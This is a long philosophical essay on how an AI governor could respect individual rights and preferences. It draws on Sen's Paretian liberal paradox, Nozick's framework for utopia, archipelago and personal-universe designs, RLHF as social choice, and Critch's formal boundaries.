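The prude ranks them z, x, y. He would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The lewd reader ranks them x, y, z, because he would enjoy the book but would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. Suppose each man has the final say on whether he reads the book or nobody does.

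| Comparison | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x or y | Both men prefer x | x above y |
| y or z | The lewd reader's right | y above z |
| z or x | The prude's right | z above x |

The results form a circle, so no option is best. If the governor gives the book to the lewd reader, both men would prefer that the prude had it. If it makes the prude read the book, it overrules his choice about his own reading, and if it burns the book, it overrules the lewd reader's choice about his.

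The theorem concerns any rule that takes everyone's rankings and produces a ranking for society in which, whatever options are available, at least one of them is best. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **The Pareto principle**, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If everyone prefers a to b, society ranks a above b.
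3. **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options, so that society ranks the pair as that person does, whatever anyone else thinks.

The proof also works when the two private choices have no option in common, unlike in the book example, where they share z. Suppose Ann is decisive between a and b, and Bob between c and d. Ann ranks the four options d, a, b, c, Bob ranks them b, c, d, a, and everyone else also prefers d to a and b to c. Ann's right puts a above b, unanimity puts b above c, Bob's right puts c above d, and unanimity puts d above a. If Ann and Bob were both decisive over the same pair, disagreeing about it would be enough to create a conflict.

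*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of lecture slides with the same title as Sen's paper, states the result with even weaker rights, which work in only one direction. The circle would still appear if the prude had a right to refuse the book but not to read it, and the lewd reader had a right to read it but not to refuse it.

### What a cleverer governor could not fix

Many communities would never run into this problem, because if nobody cares what other people read, letting everyone choose for themselves satisfies all three conditions. All eight billion people also rarely share a preference, so the Pareto principle as Sen used it would seldom apply to the whole world. But *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which analyses AI systems as social choice rules, uses a stronger version. It excludes an option if there is an alternative that at least one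 person prefers and nobody considers worse. Under that version, the two readers are enough to produce the contradiction even if everybody else on Earth is indifferent to who reads the book.

The proof already assumes that the governor knows both rankings perfectly, so using more intelligence to find out what people want wouldn't avoid the result. The governor might look for a fourth option, such as buying a second copy. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two men's choices aren't independent, because at most one of them can read the single copy, and sketches a model where each person has a separate world that nobody else can alter. Conflict is still possible when choices are separate, as in an example associated with the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Two neighbours who hate each other are each free to paint their own house, and each would accept a colour he loathes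 if the other had to do the same. Left alone, they both choose their favourite colours, although both would have preferred the two ugly houses.

The science blog Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem to cases where people understand the same options differently, and found that rights and unanimity still conflict. Such differences had once seemed to offer some hope of avoiding the conflict.

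Replacing people's present wishes with extrapolated ones doesn't escape the theorem either, because it applies to any set of rankings. Extrapolation would help only if people who knew more stopped having nosy preferences that clash. Yudkowsky hoped that hatreds would mostly cancel out, which might resolve the case of the two house painters. But the prude's wish comes from a moral conviction, and it could survive a great deal of reflection.

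A governor might also consider how strongly people feel. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI system is not limited to combining people's rankings, and that information about the intensity of their preferences could avoid some problems of aggregation. With the two readers, however, the governor still has to choose x, y or z, and each choice breaks either the Pareto principle or somebody's right, however strong the preferences are.

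Better information about how strongly people hold their preferences might even weaken the case for rights. Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* lists the economist Yew-Kwang Ng among those who replied to Sen in 1971. Ng suggested that liberalism partly solves the problem of comparing different people's feelings. We let a man decide how he sleeps partly because we presume that he cares about it more than anyone else. A governor that could measure feelings would not need to presume this, and it might find that a neighbour cares more.

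### Rights before preferences

Suppose that Edith, one of Martin's neighbours, wants above all for him to be made to live without the drug. Her wish alone doesn't create Sen's contradiction, because Martin disagrees and so the Pareto principle doesn't apply. But suppose Martin is so tired of her lectures that he would give up the drug to see her lose her evening glass of wine, and that she would give up the wine to see him lose the drug. Each prefers to keep their own pleasure whatever the other does. If they choose separately, she drinks and he takes the drug, although both would prefer that neither did.

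Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that it was a mistake to treat a right as an instruction about how society should rank outcomes. On his account, which matches his view of rights as side constraints, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and social choice covers only what remains. The prude declines the book, which removes x, and the lewd reader takes it, which removes z. Only y is left, so there is nothing to rank and no circle. Similarly, Martin's choice removes every outcome in which someone makes him stop, and nobody weighs Edith's wish against his.

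This is probably the most natural reading of the non-coercion rule, but a governor that followed it would leave the two readers with an outcome they would both gladly change. The governor would also have to know beforehand which choices belong to whom, which the definitions of coercion also fail to specify.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, uses a similar device in a theorem about markets with AI agents. The classical theorem holds that, under strong assumptions, a competitive market reaches a state in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier's version compares only states that leave protected rights unchanged, while rights with a price can be traded. If Martin's right to the drug and Edith's right to her wine are both protected, the state in which they both indulge can count as efficient, because the state they would both prefer is excluded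 from the comparison. Perrier acknowledges that a state efficient under one set of institutions may be inferior under another.

Giving rights independent weight can conflict with the Pareto principle even when nobody has preferences about other people's lives. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) mentions Sen's theorem alongside a 2001 result by the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. They proved that a rule for ranking outcomes must conflict with the Pareto principle if it is continuous, meaning that it doesn't jump at tiny changes, and considers anything besides people's welfare. For example, everyone might like A and B equally while the rule ranks A higher because A respects some right. If everyone in A then lost a penny, the rule would still rank A higher, but everybody would prefer B. A right worth having is worth a penny each, so I would not count this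 as much of an objection to rights, but a governor could not describe such a rule as simply giving people what they want.

### Rights as permitted moves

Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden, among others, have described rights as the moves a person may make in a game. The rules specify what each player may do but don't rank the outcomes. In Sen's example, somebody has to decide who is offered the book first. If the governor offers it to the prude first, he knows that the lewd reader will take it if he declines. He would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader read it, so he accepts. If the lewd reader gets the first offer, he knows that the prude would leave the book unread, so he takes it. In both cases, the person who gets the first offer reads the book without being forced to.

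This approach also handles a case in which rights conflict even without the Pareto principle. One neighbour wants her wall to match the wall next door, and the other wants his to be different. Whatever the colours are, one of them would rather repaint, so no combination of colours gives both the final say over their own walls. If their rights are only permissions to paint, there is no contradiction, though they may keep repainting.

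Edith may argue with Martin, refuse to speak to him, or buy all the drug for sale in the neighbourhood and pour it away, much as the prude takes the book to keep it from someone else. She may not lock Martin in his house. The rules determine whether she may stand outside his door every night with a placard, and the order in which people move. A governor that wrote those rules could decide many private matters without overruling anyone.

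### Waivers and contracts

Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a right should lapse when using it would leave its holder worse off. If the prude uses his right to z over x, the lewd reader can then use his own right to move from z to y, which the prude likes less than x. The prude's right therefore lapses. The lewd reader keeps his right, because z is his last choice and nothing that follows from his reading could be worse for him. Society now ranks x above y and y above z, which removes the circle and makes x best.

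But the prude never agreed to give up his right. The governor would be making him read a book he detests because it had predicted that refusing would turn out badly for him. Under the same rule, Edith and Martin would both lose their rights, and the governor could take away both the wine and the drug. Edith would get her strongest wish without Martin's consent. Martin would have kept control of his own life if he had not cared about her wine.

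A contract can reach the same outcome with consent. The prude promises to read the book if the lewd reader promises not to, and each gets something he prefers to y. But once the prude has the book, he would be happiest leaving it unread, so someone has to check that he reads it. A governor could do this easily, but it would then be watching a man read in his own home and forcing him to keep reading if he stopped. Rothbard would have called the agreement a mere promise and allowed at most the loss of a deposit as the penalty for breaking it.

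Edith could also offer Martin money to give up the drug, which could work even if he has no preferences about how she lives. If he accepts, a libertarian has no objection. If he refuses, she has to accept his decision. But once people learn that Edith pays her neighbours to give up habits she disapproves of, some of them will have a reason to take up those habits. Nozick meant his distinction between productive and unproductive exchange to apply to people like this, who sell only their own good behaviour.

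### Leaving nosy preferences out

A governor could instead ignore what people want for one another and count only what they want for themselves. It would then count only the prude's wish not to read and the lewd reader's wish to read. Outcome y satisfies both wishes, so the contradiction disappears.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes a person's freedom, the range of outcomes she can bring about for herself, from her power over what happens to others. Its general result is that if people are indifferent to other people's outcomes, one set of rules Pareto-dominates another exactly when it gives everyone more freedom, so giving people what they want would be the same as leaving them free.

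Edith does not live in that world. If the governor deletes her strongest wish before it starts counting, it can hardly claim to act on everyone's preferences equally, since it counts nearly all of what Martin wants and very little of what she wants. The governor also needs a way to tell which wishes are nosy. Edith wants the man across the road to stop beating his son, which is also a preference about how someone else behaves. To keep this wish but drop the one about Martin, the governor must hold that the boy has a right not to be beaten, and that right settles the matter whether or not Edith cares.

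The opposite approach counts nosy preferences but narrows the rights. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a Pareto condition and a liberal condition can both hold, but its liberal condition protects a person's choice only between options that everyone else likes equally. Martin would lose his protection if Edith cared which option he chose, so the condition does little for people whose neighbours disapprove of their choices.

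Sen thought that liberty might ultimately depend on people coming to respect each other's personal choices. Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that freedom as non-domination faces a version of the same paradox, and that limiting the preferences people may have does not easily resolve it. A governor might be able to bring about the tolerance Sen hoped for by influencing Edith until she stopped minding, but that would remove the conflict by changing her, which she has not asked for.

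### Judging other people's answers

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of the leading chatbots were using to shape their models' behaviour. In RLHF, human labellers compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Mishra concluded that no democratic form of RLHF could respect every user's private preferences, and recommended aligning models narrowly with particular groups or tasks.

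The paper's example doesn't produce Sen's contradiction. Two labellers rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that it is too complicated for either label (3). The first labeller ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both prefer 3 to 1, and Mishra gives the second labeller the final say between 2 and 3, so statement 2 comes first. A circular ranking would require the second labeller to rank them 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit someone keen to deny that the party is fascist. Mishra also claims that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but Sen's theorem guarantees a conflict only for some combinations of preferences.

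*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work that describes more exactly what RLHF does when people disagree, though most of it concerns problems other than Sen's. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward model, standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. For the two readers, x wins three quarters of its comparisons with the other options, z wins half and y wins a quarter. Training on their judgements would therefore favour making the prude read the book. This result is consistent with their shared preference for x over y, but it overrides the prude's right because the comparisons contain no information about whose reading is at stake.

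A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in direct comparisons. Applied to the two readers, it could choose x, z or any mixture of the two, but never y, the outcome when each man decides for himself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between such methods and social choice theory have appeared only in preprints.

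Labellers may also lie. If the prude reported the ranking z, y, x, all three options would tie at one half, and he might well prefer that to the certainty of reading the book. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, with k labellers, any method that removes every incentive to lie has a worst-case shortfall of at least (k − 1)/k, which is a half for two labellers and 99 per cent for a hundred. The shortfall may be far smaller in ordinary disagreements.

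The design of RLHF also lets in nosy preferences, since labellers mostly judge answers that other people will receive. If Edith were a labeller, she could mark down every frank answer about drugs, and the resulting model would be less frank with Martin. Personalised models would reduce this problem by learning from each user's preferences, although Halpern and colleagues warn that such models could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. With personalised models, Edith could have one that never mentioned the drug, but she would still want Martin's model to refuse him.

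## Archipelagos and personal universes: a separate world for everyone who wants one

Edith and Martin might get on better if they lived apart. Edith could move to a town where nobody takes the drug, and Martin to one where anyone may. They wouldn't have to settle their argument, and a governor would only have to keep the towns from attacking each other. But somebody would still have to guard the borders, and some residents, such as children, would never have chosen to live there.

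### Four designs

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a "framework for utopia". Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) divides his argument into three steps. Nozick defines utopia as the best of all possible worlds, argues that no single society would be best for everyone, and concludes that only a "meta-utopia", in which people can build and join many different worlds, could be stable. For the second step, he lists people as different as Socrates, Elizabeth Taylor, Gandhi and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for all of them.

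In Nozick's framework, any group may found a community with whatever rules it likes, and people may leave for any other community that will accept them. The minimal state stops communities from forcing their rules on outsiders. The communities need not be libertarian. They may ban books, regulate sex or require members to share everything they own, and they don't have to let members stay while opting out of the rules.

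Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, worked out a more detailed version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged. In it, a wizard reveals a chain of unsettled islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony writes a charter and admits people who agree with it. A central government called UniGov bans war, stops pollution that harms other colonies, and lets each colony decide how much outside media it receives. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy.

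Alexander was trying to deal with harms that a strict rule against force doesn't cover. A tobacco billboard doesn't use force on anyone, but more people may get cancer in a town full of them. In the Archipelago, people who worry about this can live where there are no billboards, without banning them for everyone else.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagined a superintelligence as a "benevolent dictator". According to the summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people approve. The AI divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as religion, art or pleasure. Universal rules forbid people to harm one another, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own rules. People may move between sectors when they like. The AI carries out every punishment,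 but someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose permanent banishment from the sector instead.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, went furthest and proposed a separate simulated universe for each person. He assumed that an AI could learn any one person's values and argued that the hardest remaining problem was combining the values of different people. He thought this was probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, and separate universes avoid the need to do it. Each universe keeps adjusting to its user, who may choose to be a king, a slave or a villain, and the other inhabitants are characters in the simulation. Outside, a superintelligence acts as the "operating system" of the physical world. Users can visit one another's universes or share one, with a right to "divorce" if sharing goes badly. Yampolskiy lists no universal rules,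 but his design needs at least a rule against tampering with other people's universes.

| Design | Guarding exit | Preventing attack | Informing children | Effects that cross borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Freedom to move, though contracts may limit it | The minimal state | Necessary, but he left the method open | A way of settling disputes between communities |
| Archipelago | Embassies, free transport and a capital open to all | A common army | A compulsory class | Limits on pollution and unwanted media |
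| Tegmark's sectors | Free movement under the AI's protection | A ban on weapons, enforced by the AI | Basic education from the AI | The universal rules |
| Personal universes | "Divorce" from shared universes | Security for the physical world and the simulations | Not discussed | Division of energy and computing power |

The more completely these designs separate people, the more those people depend on whoever keeps them apart. If UniGov closed its embassies, an islander could still build a boat to leave. But someone in a personal universe sees and hears only what the system shows him, so he might never learn that the governor had stopped letting people out.

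Separation also leaves some people dissatisfied. Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopian. If Edith is "existential", she only wants to live in a town without the drug. If she is a "missionary", she wants to persuade everyone to give it up, but not force them. If she is an "imperialist", she would force them. The framework lets an imperialist Edith run her own town as she likes, but she still knows that Martin is taking the drug a hundred miles away. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, defends counting only people's preferences about their own community, arguing that these are the largest non-arbitrary set that could all be satisfied at once. That is a good reason to ignore Edith's wish about Martin, but it means the framework escapes Sen's theorem by leaving out nosy preferences.

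### A king and two farmers

Nozick's main argument depends on a test of stability. He supposes that each person can create any world, inhabitants included, by imagining it. The inhabitants can do the same, and can leave for the worlds they imagine. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and believe would last. Nozick calls a world that some people aren't allowed to leave an "east-berlin". The members of a world can refuse a newcomer, and will accept one only if doing so leaves them no worse off.

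Suppose a king and two farmers produce 24 sacks of grain a year, but the farmers would produce only 20 without the king's organising. If he takes 16 sacks, each farmer gets 4. They would have 10 each in a world without him, so they leave together and his world collapses. To keep them, he can take no more than the 4 sacks his organising adds. Nozick reaches the same result by comparing worlds to firms that compete for workers. Worlds bid against one another until each member receives what he contributes, unless everyone in a world agrees to share on some other principle.

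Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that the model behind this result sets both the cost of leaving a world and the cost of creating a new one at zero. If leaving costs each farmer the equivalent of 3 sacks a year, the farmers will stay for 7 sacks each, and the king can take 10. In general, if leaving costs each farmer m sacks, the king can take 4 + 2m. Nobody leaves, so the world looks as stable as before, but part of the reason is now the cost of leaving.

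Bader therefore accepts stability as proof of utopia only where people lose nothing by moving and nobody is coerced. He adds that people may stay in a worse community because they can't coordinate, are mistaken about the alternatives or are weak-willed. Suppose the farmers again lose nothing by moving, and the king takes 12 sacks. Each of the two farmers gets 6 sacks by staying and would get 10 if both left, but could grow only 5 alone, so neither wants to go first.

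A governor could make exit cheaper by paying for transport, temporary housing and reliable information about other communities. This would need funding, and Alexander's UniGov does collect taxes. Bader notes that reducing such costs might take more than a minimal state. Nozick offered the framework as an independent argument for the minimal state, but if stability is meaningful only when exit is cheap, the argument may support a larger state than he wanted.

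The right to leave is also worth little to someone whom no other community will admit. A man who needs constant nursing may cost any community more than it thinks he contributes. Nozick's partial answer is that a newcomer can gain a great deal from his neighbours' company while hardly burdening them. Some communities would also take the man in out of kindness or religious duty. Alexander doesn't rely on this, and requires the capital to accept anyone who comes.

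Nozick admitted he hadn't shown that any stable worlds exist. If a community of n people produced n² sacks and shared them equally, each would get n sacks, so everyone would keep leaving for a larger community. A stable world can also be terrible, because its members may all accept an atrocious principle.

Making it easy to leave may change less than supporters hope. Alexander observed that Americans can easily move to another state, and many could move to Canada, but few move to get policies they prefer. They have homes, jobs, friends and relatives where they are, and even if UniGov pays for a person's ticket, it can't send her friends along with her.

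### News from outside

Nozick worried that some communities would keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them from leaving. UniGov's rule on unwanted media could help them do it. The rule lets a colony of anarcho-primitivists keep out televisions, which seems fair if everybody there came to get away from television. But the same rule lets leaders decide what reaches members who have started to have doubts.

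Suppose Ruth joined a strict religious colony at 25 and, at 40, wonders whether doctors elsewhere can treat her illness. The colony can reasonably refuse to put up posters about foreign hospitals. But if it can also punish her for asking at the embassy, her right to leave means little, because she can't choose to go somewhere she has never heard of. A governor could let communities keep outside news out of their shared life while protecting any member who asks for it privately. This rule would prohibit a community whose members know nothing of the outside world, even if every founder wanted one, because members would have to know there was somebody to ask.

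Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable for users to forget that they are not in the physical world. He wants to protect them from solipsism syndrome, the feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. But a user who has forgotten that there is an outside world can't ask to go there, even if he is free to leave at any moment.

The governor might solve this by waking people up from time to time. Yampolskiy suggests measuring users' satisfaction by asking them inside the simulation and again outside it, while they watch a recording of themselves. In the outside interview, the governor could also ask whether they wanted to go back. That interview might devastate someone who had spent ten happy years with a simulated family, and he might have asked beforehand never to be woken. He would then be held to an earlier wish, much like Martin, but unlike Martin in March, he would not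 know what he was missing.

### Fifteen years later

Ruth agreed to the colony's rules when she arrived. Suppose that at 25 she also signed a contract to stay for life, and now she wants to leave. Bader shows that Nozick's arguments conflict here. Under Nozick's theory of rights, the colony may hold her to the contract, and doing so isn't coercion because she agreed to it. Under his argument about utopia, it is coercion, because force is now keeping her in a community she no longer thinks best. A governor has to choose between these answers, and if it chose the first, a single contract could make the colony an east-berlin for Ruth. The compromise that suited Martin's contract, letting communities enforce short commitments but not permanent ones, would help her too.

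Even if Ruth signed nothing, she may find it very hard to leave. She owns nothing, her skills are of little use elsewhere, and her friends will never speak to her again. Tegmark's sectors can put people in the same position. A couple whose relationship breaks a local law may choose exile over prison, but exile means losing everyone who stays behind. On Nozick's view, nobody has coerced Ruth. He imagined a world where almost everybody lives in communist communities and no other kind is viable. Nozick wrote that a man who dislikes sharing has no alternative there but to conform, yet the others don't force him and have no duty to make his nonconformity possible. On this view Ruth keeps her negative liberty, but she has very little practical ability to use it.

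She may also be content. In that case the colony passes Nozick's test, but it would also pass if the elders had brainwashed her. Bader points out that the test depends only on what present members prefer now, so a community could become stable by changing the minds of its unhappy members, or even by killing them. Nozick did forbid people to imagine a world if they knew its inhabitants would want above all to live there, even as slaves. But this restricts only how people design new inhabitants, so it doesn't cover the slow effect of fifteen years of obedience on a woman who arrived with wishes of her own.

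A governor couldn't settle the matter just by asking Ruth whether she was happy, but it could find out whether the elders had lied to her about the outside, threatened her or cut her off from her family, and whether other members had left and come back to visit. It might offer her a month away at public expense. If she knew what was available, could afford to go and still stayed, it would be hard to call her unfree, however unpleasant the colony looked to anyone else. Her consent at 25 would matter much less than whether she could still leave freely at 40.

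### Children of the founders

Ruth's daughter never signed a charter, and Nozick left the problem of children like her unsolved. He conceded that somebody must make sure children learn about other communities, and that a strict community might think it vital to keep its children from hearing about a sexually free one nearby.

Alexander gave children more attention than anything else in UniGov's work. He imagined conservative Christians whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to an embassy and fly the next day to a colony that suits her. Because an abused child may not know that escape is possible, UniGov also enforces strict laws on raising children and sends a teacher to every colony. The teacher gives a class, required for every child, that describes the other colonies and explains how to leave. Tegmark's AI similarly gives every child a basic education that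 includes the right to move.

The class is a large exception to leaving communities alone. Parents may have founded the colony so that their children would never hear of the others, and the class defeats that purpose. A governor can justify the class without claiming to know better than the parents how to live, because the parents' agreement to the charter bound only them, not their children. But the governor also has to decide what the class teaches. Alexander wants children to receive a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and a class that presents atheism as one reasonable option among several will not seem neutral to people who believe atheism leads to hell.

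Courts already face a mild form of this conflict. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade, on grounds of religious freedom. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, argued that the children's own views should count as well.

The governor must also choose the age at which a child can decide to leave. An eight-year-old who asks to leave after an argument about bedtime probably shouldn't be allowed to, while one whose father beats him should get help whether or not he asks. These decisions require judgements about maturity, family life and harm, much like those that family courts make now, so nobody can make them by applying a rule about borders.

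Alexander suggests charging higher taxes to families who use a high-tax colony's excellent schools and then move to another colony before paying for them. Parents who planned this have little to complain about, but the tax is harder to justify for their daughter. She didn't ask for the education, and she would be charged for leaving a place she didn't choose.

UniGov's threats would also need more care. Alexander wrote that if a colony tries to keep someone from leaving, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". He presumably didn't mean this literally, since burning the city would kill the children UniGov was supposed to protect, along with neighbours who had done nothing. A governor under a side constraint would have to fetch the person who wanted to leave and restrain only the people who got in the way.

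Yampolskiy doesn't discuss children, and his design has no obvious place for them. A girl who grew up in her mother's personal universe would be a real person in a world built around somebody else. If she got her own universe at birth, simulated adults would have to raise her in a world that kept adjusting to her wishes. But a baby doesn't yet have wishes about what sort of person to become, so whoever programmed her first universe would largely be choosing those wishes for her.

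### Company made to order

Yampolskiy describes the other inhabitants of a personal universe as "philosophical zombies", beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If he is right, a user can lie to them, leave them or kill them without wronging anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether such beings are possible. Many think consciousness depends on how a system processes information. On that view, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a person's thinking would be a person.

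His standard of realism makes this worry more serious. He wants simulations that users can't tell from the physical world even by running tests, and the easiest way to produce a perfectly convincing human friend might be to create a human mind. He counts it as an advantage that if the AI running a universe fails, only that universe and its virtual inhabitants are at risk, but this is reassuring only if the inhabitants can't suffer.

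Suppose Tom asks for a wife who adores him. If she is conscious and the system built her to adore him, she will never ask to leave, so her staying will be no evidence that she is free. Nozick's ban on designing contented slaves would forbid creating her. If the system gives her an ordinary mind, she may leave Tom within a week, and she is then entitled to her own universe, which would draw on the same limited stock of energy and computing power. If its owner was cruel, a private world full of conscious people who couldn't leave would be a small version of Yudkowsky's hell polis. The governor, like the Sysop, would therefore have to check what people created, even in universes that were supposed to be private.

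The governor might be able to avoid creating new minds by playing every character itself. An actor can play a grieving widow without grieving, and a superintelligence might manage thousands of roles at once, but it would have to avoid simulating any character in so much detail that the character began to feel something. If it succeeded, Tom's wife would have no claims of her own, but Tom would be spending his life with the governor playing her part.

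Simulated company also fails to give many people what they want. Earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give its users any experience they liked. He thought many people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things and not just feel as if they were doing them. A man who wants his brother's forgiveness doesn't get it from a character who looks like his brother, even if he forgets that the character isn't his brother and dies happy. The system could put Edith in a universe with a sober, simulated Martin. She would believe her wish had come true while the real Martin carried on as before.

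Yampolskiy claims that his proposal is strictly better for everyone except people who want others' values to be less satisfied. This exception is too narrow, because it leaves out people like the man with the brother, who wishes no one harm but wants something only another person can give. Yampolskiy partly allows for this by letting people share a universe, but they must first find a set of values they can all accept, and he admits that the universe will then fit each of them less well. They therefore face, on a small scale, the problem of combining values that he set out to avoid.

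The "divorce" option settles these disagreements in favour of whoever wants to leave, which is surely better than holding people captive. The person left behind could ask for a simulated replacement. A man's former wife, for example, might object to his keeping a perfect likeness of her that never argues, and the likeness might also object if it were conscious.

### Dividing up space

Discussions about settling space now include the idea of a separate world for each set of values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought ask whether groups that never agree about what is good could still each get most of what they want by trading. For instance, people who mainly want the Earth to stay beautiful might happily leave distant galaxies to people who want to create as many good lives as possible, since the two groups would compete for very little.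 They also warn that threats could ruin such bargains, because a group that can create something others abhor may demand a larger share in return for not doing so.

Settlements under Forethought's nightwatchmen would resemble Nozick's framework on a much larger scale, but distance would make leaving much harder. An islander can reach the next colony in an afternoon, while someone born in a settlement ten light years from its nearest neighbour would need more than ten years to get there, even if the governor paid for the journey.

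The main objection to dividing people into separate worlds is that they would lose what they gain by living together. Nozick took this seriously and argued that nobody would choose to be the "queen bee" of a world of inferior beings. He thought people would rather live among equals with different talents, and enjoy seeing others develop abilities they have neglected in themselves. A community of people who agree about everything might be peaceful but dull, and its members might not discover what they were missing.

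When people live together, one person's departure can hurt those who stay. Bader imagines a community that would fail if one member left for a place she liked better. Suppose she is the only doctor in a village with 200 other people. Forcing her to stay would let the other 200 keep the life they consider best, so a governor that tried to maximise the number of people in their ideal community would take away her freedom to leave. Nozick would let her go. He wrote that the conductor Arturo Toscanini's musicians had no right to a say in whether he retired, even though his retirement would have ended their livelihood. This protects the doctor, but the 200 other villagers may have to move even though their own wishes never changed.

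Separation would also make it harder for communities to learn from one another. Nozick doubted that anybody could design a perfect society by thought alone, and he wanted people to try many patterns, abandon the bad ones and copy the good. He insisted that communities try their ideas in real life and not merely simulate them on a computer. This process only works if people hear how other communities are doing, which is a further reason not to let communities shut out all news. In sealed personal universes, people would learn nothing from one another's mistakes. The governor would still learn from everyone, since Yampolskiy expects the choices people make in their universes to provide very valuable data for improving AI.

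## Formal boundaries around each person, and influence that uses no force

A governor that keeps towns apart needs to know each town's border, and one that protects individuals needs to know each person's. Libertarians usually locate a person's border with a theory of rights. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, has tried to locate it in the physical pattern of causes and effects instead, so that two observers who disagreed about ethics could still measure it and get the same result. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his examples, which include a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer network's firewall and a national border.

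If Critch's method worked, a governor could recognise interference before anyone had settled what people's rights were, which would avoid the circularity of moralised accounts of coercion.

### Inside, outside and the surfaces between them

Critch gave his definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the whole state of the world at each moment into four parts.

| Part | Symbol | For a cell | For a house |
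|---|---|---|---|
| The inside, or "viscera" | V | The cell's contents | The rooms and the people in them |
| The active surface | A | Pumps that push substances out | Whatever the residents say, send or carry out |
| The perceptual surface | P | Receptors that detect chemicals | The doorbell, the letterbox and the windows |
| The outside | E | The surrounding fluid | The street and the rest of the world |

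The inside mostly controls the active surface, and the outside mostly controls the perceptual one. Critch also requires the inside and its surfaces to make decisions that keep the arrangement going. A cell, for example, repairs its membrane, whereas a soap bubble does nothing to maintain itself.

Influence should enter only through P and leave only through A. Critch measures how much takes some other route:

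Infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits you learn about X from Y if you already know Z. "Agg" combines the values for all moments, for instance by averaging them. Infiltration is zero if, once you know the present state of the inside and both surfaces, also knowing the outside doesn't help you predict the inside and its actions. Exfiltration is zero if, once you know the outside and both surfaces, also knowing the inside doesn't help you predict what happens next outside. A burglar who tunnels into the cellar adds to infiltration, and a spy who reads the residents' thoughts through the wall adds to exfiltration. Real boundaries always leak a little, so Critch requires only approximate separation.

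### Edith and the heater

Suppose Martin is in his house with a heater. Edith stands outside and tosses a coin every minute to decide whether she wants the heater on or off. She can ring the bell and ask him, or use a radio remote that she has secretly paired with the heater.

| What Edith does | Infiltration per minute |
|---|---|
| She asks at the door, and Martin decides for himself | 0 bits |
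| The remote sets the heater to match her coin | 1 bit |
| The remote works half the time, and otherwise the heater switches at random | 0.19 bits |
| The remote turns the heater off every minute, whatever the coin shows | 0 bits |
| She asks at the door, and Martin always does what she says | 0 bits |

When Edith asks at the door, her coin affects the heater only through what Martin hears, so anyone who knows what he heard learns nothing more about the heater from the coin. With the remote, the coin determines what the heater does when either outcome was otherwise equally likely, which gives exactly one bit. If the remote works half the time, the heater matches the coin 75 per cent of the time, and the formula gives 1 − 0.81, or 0.19 bits.

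The formula also gives zero when Edith turns the heater off every minute, even though she controls it completely. Her behaviour never varies, so an observer learns nothing new by watching her. A governor that interfered with everybody in the same way every day could score zero for the same reason. One critic of Critch's definition argued that it should depend on interventions instead, which here means asking what the heater would have done if Edith had acted differently. This would detect her control, but it requires a reliable model of events that never happened.

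Critch's formula would not help if Martin became so devoted to Edith that he obeyed her every request. Changing her request would change what the heater does, but her influence would still reach him through his ears, as it is supposed to. The formula detects even weak influence, but only when it takes the wrong route, so it would not register Edith's influence however strong it was.

The researcher Abram Demski raised a more technical objection to this kind of boundary, which statisticians call a Markov blanket. He argued that if the variables describe small fixed regions of space, it is hard to choose a set of them that keeps surrounding a grasshopper that might hop either way. One reply was that a blanket can be a statistical relation rather than a fixed set of places. According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski later changed his mind.

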